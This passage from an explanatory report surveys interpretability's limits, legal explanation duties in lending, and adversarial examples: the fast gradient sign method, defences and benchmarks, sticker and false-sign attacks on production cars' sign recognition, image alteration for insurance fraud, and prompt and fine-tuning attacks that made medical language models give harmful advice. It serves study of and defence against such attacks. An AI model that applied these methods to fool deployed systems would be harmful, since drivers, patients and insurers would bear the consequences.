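Some of this instability may come from the original model rather than the stand-ins. In the same study, substituting synonyms changed the original model's next-word prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful stand-in should reflect such changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used formal verification to bound the gap between a stand-in and the original. Retraining one stand-in reduced the proven bound by about 90%, but even then only two or three of its top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording.

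Tests of circuits have a similar weakness. Researchers usually check a circuit by replacing the signals in the rest of the network and seeing whether the behaviour persists, but this puts the circuit in an artificial environment. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits on four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better result on a standard score.

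Interpretability research can therefore help people find particular faults, but it cannot yet show that a network has none. Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. They add that understanding a model's mechanism is assumed to make it safer, but that this assumption is largely untested.

### Should high-stakes models have to be interpretable?

Rudin recommends that developers avoid opacity in high-stakes decisions by using models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems that add up a few points. On structured data, where each input is a meaningful quantity such as age or income, Rudin argues that deep networks are often not significantly more accurate than much simpler models, though many people assume they are. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts re-arrest about as well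 as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Models with fewer inputs also reduce the risk of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

Interpretable models can also help developers improve their data. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms, while interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and led to much larger gains. Rudin therefore proposes forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would require companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate an interpretable one would be.

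This case is strong for lending and much weaker for X-rays, since a pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision but argues that developers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one such network, designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps did change when the researchers randomised its weights. But a doctor who knows which patch mattered may still not know what the network detected in it.

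The opposing view is that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. They used both because patients got better. Plausible explanations have also done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. On this view, regulators should demand good trials and approve a network only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can read it, more patients will go undiagnosed.

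Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a hospital can demand both trials and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat. An explanation may reveal that a model is clinically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial. They also object to comparing diagnostic software with drugs. It may be more like an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists are allowed to operate because it can fail in ways the operator needs to control.

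An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, and human bodies are similar enough for trial results to carry over fairly well. A network, however, may lose accuracy with a new scanner or after retraining. The argument from medicine therefore holds for a fixed network in the setting where researchers tested it, and weakens as the setting changes.

According to Cinà and colleagues, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues take a third position, that explanations can be useful for studying a model's overall behaviour but not for judging a single decision. Users cannot usually tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes how this could happen. If a map highlights the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist may find a suspicious feature there and assume that the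 network responded to it. But the network may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area. As the study's title indicates, explanations can make doctors more trusting and confident. If an explanation increases trust and confidence just as much when the network is wrong, it makes automation bias worse.

Cinà and colleagues answer that the problem mainly affects images. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that a prediction depended on body mass index and glucose can judge whether that is reasonable. They also suggest that doctors could use explanations to notice and report faults that affect many patients. These points fairly limit Ghassemi's argument, provided the explanation method has correctly identified the inputs that mattered. For scans, Ghassemi's position looks right at present.

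Human experts are opaque too, as defenders of opaque networks often point out. A radiologist cannot describe what happens in their visual cortex, and people sometimes invent reasons for a decision after making it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system must be able to explain itself to deserve trust. It is a weaker reply to the argument that opacity creates risk, because we have other ways of predicting how people will fail. Radiologists share a training, and long experience has shown what they tend to miss. A radiologist who has worked only with adults will probably hesitate over a child's X-ray, whereas a network trained on adults may label it with full confidence. Networks are easier to test, since researchers can run one on thousands of variations of the same scan, which would be impractical with a radiologist. But the value of this testing depends on choosing the right variations.

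### Legal duties to explain a refused loan

In lending, explaining a decision is a legal duty as well as a safeguard. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The regulation that implements the Act does not accept "you failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored.

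With a points-based model, a lender can find the main reason for a refusal by arithmetic. Suppose applicants who just pass get an average of 40 points for payment history and 30 for income, and a refused applicant got 15 and 28. She fell 25 points short on payment history and only 2 on income, so payment history is the main reason. A deep network has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of one input depends on all the others. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method, so the reasons in its letter to the applicant can be wrong in all the ways that a surrogate's explanations can. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons.

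European law was less clear for several years. Huang and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mandates a "right to explanation", while Rudin noted that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU Court of Justice settled part of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

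The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that gives reasons the model never used. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". Rudin considers such explanations inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. However, a lender can check them by running the model again, even if it is a deep network. In the same way, it is easy to confirm that the toy network's diagnosis flips when the first input rises by 0.075. This shows what would have changed the result, but not whether the model had a good reason to depend on that input.

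Lenders may not fully understand the models they use. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 34% of respondents said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they understood them only partly. The main reason for this partial understanding was the use of models bought from other companies. These can be opaque to a lender because the seller keeps details secret, as well as because the models are inherently hard to interpret.

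## Adversarial perturbations: how a small change alters the output

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network give a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A computer can use a network's weights to search for inputs that the network will get wrong, even though people cannot identify those inputs by reading the weights. The computer often finds one very close to an input that the network labels correctly.

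Adversarial perturbations can drastically reduce a network's accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The network correctly labelled 94.1% of the unaltered photographs, but only 0.7% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

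### A formal definition

Let *f*(*x*) be the label the network gives to an input *x*, and *c*(*x*) its true class. Then *x* + *d* is an adversarial example within a limit ε if

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), while ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε and *c*(*x* + *d*) = *c*(*x*).

The norm ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change. Researchers mostly use two norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker can alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

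In the toy X-ray network, raising the first input by 0.075 reversed the diagnosis. Near (0, 1), the "pneumonia" score leads by −27*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, so lowering the second input also reduces the lead. The maximum norm allows an attacker to change both inputs at once, and changing each by 0.07 is then enough to reverse the diagnosis.

Some definitions require only that the label changes, while others require that the new label is wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the definitions nearly coincide when the network is right about *x* and the change is too small to affect the true class. No program can compute the true class, so researchers keep ε small and assume that the class stays the same. The norm is only a rough guide to what a person would notice. For example, moving an X-ray sideways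 by one pixel can produce a large *d*, even though the shift wouldn't matter to a radiologist.

An adversarial example differs from an ordinary error, which occurs on an unaltered input. Test accuracy measures how often ordinary errors occur, but not how small a change would make the network mislabel an input it gets right. Adversarial examples also differ from distribution shift. A new scanner changes all of a hospital's images in the same way, whatever network processes them, while an attacker chooses each perturbation to exploit a particular network. Random noise of the same size usually does no harm.

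### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a score is simply Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. To raise it as much as possible under the maximum norm, an attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. The score then rises by

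ε Σ |*w*ᵢ| = ε*mn*,

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* the average absolute weight. The limit ε does not depend on *n*, but the effect grows with it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, although each value contributes only about 0.00004. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, this shift can lower the probability from 95% to 5%.

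If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel out. With every weight at either 0.01 or −0.01, the score typically moves by 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015, which is almost 400 times less. This is why a network can be accurate on noisy images and still fail on images with an invisible, carefully chosen change.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but an attacker can calculate the gradient of its loss with respect to the input, much as a saliency map does for a score. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear around *x* and sets

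*d* = ε sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*)),

where θ stands for the weights, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits with an ε of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits legible. One deep network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, for which the formula gives the exact worst case, went from 1.6% errors to 99%. Depth is therefore not necessary for the problem to arise.

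*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) challenges this account by pointing out that the ordinary score also grows with the number of inputs, so a shift of 5.9 might be negligible. This is a fair point about the calculation, since the score for a uniformly grey image with all values at 0.5 could be about 2 if the signs of the weights are random, or over 700 if they are all positive. But the paper also offers a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples at all, which is hard to reconcile with the logistic regression that failed on 99% of its digits.

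The other objection is that a deep ReLU network is exactly linear only as long as the same neurons output zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient version and found that it crosses many linear pieces, more than lines in random directions do. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account, but it rules out only exact linearity. The network's output can still be nearly linear along that line if the pieces have similar slopes, and an attack that assumes linearity works well. A more serious problem is that the linear account does not explain why training produces weights that let so many tiny changes add up to a large effect.

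### Does high-dimensional geometry make them inevitable?

Another explanation is that in high-dimensional space, even a tiny region of errors can lie close to almost every point. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a network with 500 inputs must tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. After training on 50 million points, their network made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that could move only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

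They also proved that no model can do much better on this task unless it makes fewer errors. If a model has accuracy *p* on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 inputs, this gives 0.10 for an accuracy of 99% and 0.21 for an accuracy of 99.9999%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance. The one escape is to make no errors at all, and a simpler network designed for the task did achieve this when it had unlimited training data.

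*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a broader result that applies even to perfect classifiers, if each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs. Real photographs do not seem to meet this condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that image classes occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. When they put their estimates into the theorem's formula, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for such images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the geometric argument probably does not explain practical cases by itself.

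Yet the number of pixels does matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on them, some with defences. Attacks on larger images generally needed smaller changes per pixel. Forcing a particular wrong label required only a slightly larger change than causing any error, and the difference narrowed as images grew. The researchers leave open whether the effect of image size comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks. The linear calculation also predicts such an effect, so the finding does not favour geometry over near-linearity.

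### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they have learned something true about the data. Take a task with two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and call any number computed from the input a feature, *g*(*x*), scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

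E[*y* *g*(*x*)] > 0,

and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation,

E[min over ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε of *y* *g*(*x* + *d*)] > 0.

A fragile feature helps a network predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. People recognize a cat by obvious signs such as its ears and tail. If a faint pattern of pixels predicts "cat" equally well, ordinary training does not favor the ears over the pattern, and an attacker can change the pattern without altering the ears or tail.

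Ilyas and colleagues tested this with deliberately mislabelled data. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, such as "cat" for a picture of a truck. They then trained a new network on the altered images with these labels, which looked wrong to any person. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the original network, the new one should have scored about 10% on normal photographs, the accuracy of random guessing. It scored 63.3%. In a harder version, images of the same class all received the same wrong label, so their visible content was consistently misleading. Accuracy was still 43.7%. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments, they got 62.0% and 33.4%.

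Perturbations can carry usable information about real cats. This is the best evidence for telling the explanations apart, because neither near-linearity nor geometry implies it. It also explains why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

Fragile features do not explain all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran found a way to make examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this work, networks trained on these examples scored 11.3% and 7.8% on normal photographs, so they had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Such examples look like real bugs, meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. They are also unstable. The network classified about 86% of them correctly again after a random crop, rotation or similar alteration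 of the kind used in training.

To find out how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. They measured how far each successful perturbation moved the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. With a limit of 1/255, 64.3% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 and so were mostly bugs. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. The measure assumes that the copies learn the same features, which may not hold for every type of network. Still, a training method that makes networks less sensitive to changes in their weights cut the share scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8% without making the features harder to manipulate, which supports the view that the two weaknesses are separate.

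A newer proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can slightly change many features that overlap with a target feature, until the small effects add up. In toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons, more superposition generally went with more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced both. In a real image network, they could show only the effect of this training, and only through an indirect measure.

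This explanation and the fragile-features account could both be true. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that networks trained against attacks drop fragile features and so have fewer features to represent. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The fragile-features account currently has the strongest experimental support for perturbations of the size researchers usually test. An attacker probably manipulates these features partly through many small effects that add up.

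### Training against the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, which changes the goal of training from low average loss to low loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + *d*, *y*) ].

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, and the developer's is the outer minimum. For a weighted sum, the inner problem can be solved exactly because the worst perturbation lowers the correct label's lead by ε Σ |*w*ᵢ|. In the example with 150,528 values, the correct label would have to lead by more than 5.9 to withstand that perturbation. Deep networks have no such formula, so developers approximate the worst perturbation with repeated small gradient steps, and they repeat the process for every batch of training images as the weights change.

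Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by a single gradient step, which cut its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%, because random noise almost never resembles the worst-case change.

Adversarial training requires a lot of data and computation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest such effort on CIFAR-10, a dataset of thumbnails in ten classes, used 300 million different images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Adversarial training also tends to make networks less accurate on unaltered images. According to the fragile-features account, this happens because the training removes signals that helped the network classify ordinary images correctly.

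### Broken defences and standard tests

Developers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of the well-known ones have failed once attackers took them into account. Talluri (2026) recounts several cases in *AUTO-ART*, a review of how researchers test robustness. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation, a method that trains one network on another's outputs. Anish Athalye and colleagues then broke seven defences from one 2018 conference.

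Many of these defences had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. For example, the toy network's "pneumonia" score is flat around (0.7, 1), so an attacker can't use its gradient to find a change that raises the score, though a larger change would do so. An attack that relies on the gradient fails, and the developer reports that the network is robust. An attacker can get round this by replacing the flat function with a smooth approximation, or by trying changes to the input and watching the output.

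Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the size limit. It therefore depends on which attacks are tried, and developers who test their own defence have little incentive to find a stronger attack. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One of the four uses no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and, by Talluri's account, robust accuracy was lower than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

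A standard test makes results comparable, but it gives only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack may exist. Talluri cites a later attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. Only a mathematical proof can guarantee that no attack within the perturbation limit will succeed. The figures also apply to only one kind of change. When researchers tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack and counted the worst result for each, the models did worse than random guessing.

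### How robust the best networks are

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Images and size limit | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
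|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These are large gains over ordinary networks, which score close to zero under the same attacks. But an attacker whose changes are limited under the maximum norm can still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. The share is about the same on ImageNet, where the limit is only half as large.

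The robust CIFAR-10 model also makes 6.4% errors on unaltered images, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary model. Part of that difference comes from the networks' designs. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were on average between 4 and 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the category. A hospital would have to accept this loss of accuracy on every scan, attacked or not, so whether robustness is worth having depends on how likely an attack is. The loss may be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training does not find it.

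The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. Habibi and colleagues report a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 76.63% at the same limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. Their network consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators and tend to synchronise with their neighbours, which may stop a small disturbance from growing. The units start in random states, so the same image can produce different outputs. They therefore used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages the gradient over 20 runs, and they warn against comparing the result directly with RobustBench scores. On unperturbed images, their network is less accurate than large adversarially trained ones.

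This result calls for caution. Another family of randomised defences, which use an image generator to clean up the input, looked strong until attackers calculated the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples. Habibi and colleagues ran further checks, including attacks that use no gradients, but the result would be more convincing if other groups tried to break the network and failed.

### Robust networks do not categorise as people do

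Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether networks that resist invisible changes also classify images more as people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet models disagreed, for example one labelling a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

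The four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The models' scores look worse than they are, because two models that disagree about a picture cannot both match the same person, so the average across the four had to be about 50%. The experiment could have shown that one model was much closer to people than the others, but it did not.

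The results for 17 other robust models are more informative because these models played no part in making the pictures. The models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement. The pictures were unusual, and all the models had trained against the same kind of perturbation, so the gap may differ for other pictures or training methods. There is still reason to expect a gap, because adversarial training controls a network's labels only within a small distance of its training images, and these pictures lay outside that distance.

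## Whether adversarial attacks threaten systems in use

Researchers can make almost any undefended image network fail by slightly changing its input. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls this a "huge threat" to automated driving. Such warnings combine two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that people will use adversarial attacks to make money or cause harm. That depends on whether anyone has a motive, whether the attack works on a finished product, and whether there is an easier way to get the same result. The other claim is that networks vulnerable to these attacks have learned unreliably, so they will also make dangerous errors when nobody is attacking them. Testing this second claim requires evidence about how networks handle ordinary changes, such as scans from a new machine, rather than evidence about attackers.

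### When the model fails but the system does not

A network is usually one part of a larger system. In a driverless car, a network detects objects in each camera frame, a tracker links the detections over time, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. If the network misses a stop sign in a few frames, it has failed, but the system as a whole has failed only if the car then drives through the junction without stopping.

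An attack that often makes a model fail may still have no effect on the system that uses it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined three attacks on four object detectors together with the tracking, planning and control software around them. According to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), even attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could leave the car's driving unchanged.

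### Hiding road signs from production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and did not reveal which car produced which result. They studied hiding attacks, which use printed stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers to fool public neural networks and then tried them on the cars, as a real attacker would probably have to.

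They reproduced three published methods and used each with two public networks. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. The five pairings of car and sign, three methods and two networks gave 30 combinations to test. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the signs every time.

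| Car and sign | Does the car remember signs? | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The stickers worked on all three runs in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar networks. These reported rates were also a poor guide to which method would work on a car. The method with a reported rate of 89.8% never succeeded, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

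The low average is only partly reassuring, because an attacker needs just one design that works. Two designs fooled Car 2's stop-sign function every time. But the researchers counted an attack as successful if a symbol was missing from a display, and a driver watching the road would still have seen the stop sign.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They counted all the cars sold by five brands, but had tested only four models, each from a different brand.

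### Why false signs are easier than hidden ones

Three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because one clear view during the approach is enough for the car to store it. The stickers therefore have to work the whole time. A false sign, such as a poster that the car mistakes for a stop sign, has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each period with probability *x*, independently of the others. Then

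chance of hiding a real sign = *x*ᵐ,

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ.

If *x* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, the chances are 3% and 97%. A researcher who averaged over camera frames would report 50% for both attacks.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to stickers they had tested outdoors on public networks. The average success rate of hiding attacks on unfamiliar networks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. A false-sign attack from one of the same papers reached 64.2%.

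The formula probably overstates the difference, because the periods are not independent. A sticker that works at one moment will often work a second later, in the same light. Memory also cannot explain all the results from the cars, since Car 1 resisted every sticker without memory and Car 2 failed despite having it.

The low speed probably made it easier for the cars to detect the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, while at 30 mph it takes less than four. If a sticker worked in 90% of one-second periods, the formula would give it about a 10% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 67% chance at 30 mph. The tests may therefore understate the risk on a normal road.

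Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, later tested false signs on production cars from two leading brands. They used an image generator to make pictures that most people see as street art or advertising but a network classifies as a road sign. In 97% of runs, the cars displayed a speed limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist. In a driving simulator, a false stop sign of this kind made the car stop in all ten runs. Older attacks never made it stop, because its network recognised the false signs only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

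Two cars are a small sample, but the result agrees with the prediction that creating false signs is easier than hiding real ones. False signs can be as dangerous as hidden ones, because an unnecessary emergency stop on a fast road could cause a collision.

### Motives in medicine

It is hard to see who would profit from confusing a stranger's car, but *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes clearer motives in American health care. Insurers use automated systems, increasingly based on machine learning, to check claims for fraud. Doctors and hospitals describe each visit with standard billing codes, and their choice of codes affects how much they are paid. Some "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided.

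Providers can also influence an insurer's decision without lying. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. It recommended using codes for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Each code is true, but the doctor picks the combination to get the claim paid. Finlayson and colleagues point out that billing departments could use adversarial techniques to automate the search for profitable combinations.

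They also describe how fraud could progress to altered images. Suppose an insurer pays for a mole's removal only if a network classifies a photograph of it as malignant. A fraudster could submit a photograph of someone else's mole. If the insurer began checking whose mole was in each photograph, the fraudster would have a reason to slightly alter a photograph of the right patient's mole instead. In a demonstration, a slight alteration changed a network's output from over 99% confidence that a mole was benign to 100% confidence that it was malignant.

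*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) explains why an identity check would catch a substituted image but not a slightly altered one. Skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can recognise a substitute, but a slight alteration leaves the distinctive marks in place. In borderline cases, even specialists disagree about the diagnosis, so a human reviewer might be unable to show that the network was wrong.

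In 2019 the threat of adversarial attacks on medical systems was still a prediction. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found sophisticated attacks in health care. In a companion piece, *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson reported finding no insurers that used image networks to approve claims. Finlayson also thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to hurt patients, since pacemakers had been hackable for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to try.

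More recent work on medical language models was also done in the laboratory. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that malicious instructions or further training on corrupted data led models to give harmful advice, such as recommending ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. It suggests that drug companies and healthcare providers could have reasons to use such methods. The paper adds to the evidence that attacks are possible but does not document one on a system in use.

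### Limits on attacks in finance

Financial data restrict an attacker more than images do. A photograph contains many thousands of values, and an attacker can change all of them a little. A credit model may have only 20 inputs, and many of these come from a credit bureau or the lender's own records, which the applicant cannot edit. The inputs must also be consistent with one another. A loan's monthly payment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, so lowering only the payment makes the application inconsistent. Some inputs, such as the number of missed payments, must be whole numbers.

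These limits largely remove the adding-up effect that makes images vulnerable. Suppose a credit score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average absolute weight of 1. If an applicant controls three inputs of average weight and changes each by 1/255, the score moves by about 0.012. Changing every value in a colour photograph by the same amount moved the score in the earlier example by 5.9, even though the weights there were 100 times smaller.

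A false credit application can differ noticeably from the true one, because the lender never sees the true one. An applicant can overstate their income by a fifth, for example, and the lender can defend against this by asking for payslips. Card fraudsters have more freedom because they choose the time and size of each payment, but the payments must still get them the money or goods they want.

Network intrusion detectors are a partial comparison, because they also work with linked and restricted data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers attacks that calculate gradients impractical against these detectors, partly because of the data restrictions and partly because outsiders cannot inspect or freely query the detector. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model a more practical threat. Simple changes may also be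 the more practical threat to bank fraud systems, which outsiders cannot inspect either. Crude attacks on machine learning do happen. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with practitioners, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against systems in use.

### Cheaper ways to cheat

Sceptics argue that attackers rarely need a change that nobody can see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product where an attacker would need such a change and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over. A criminal could alter a cheque so that a bank's network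 reads a larger amount, but a teller who compares the cheque with the transaction will notice the mismatch, so ordinary forgery may work better.

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that if a network makes errors on ordinary inputs, an attacker can keep submitting unaltered ones until the network gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this easier.

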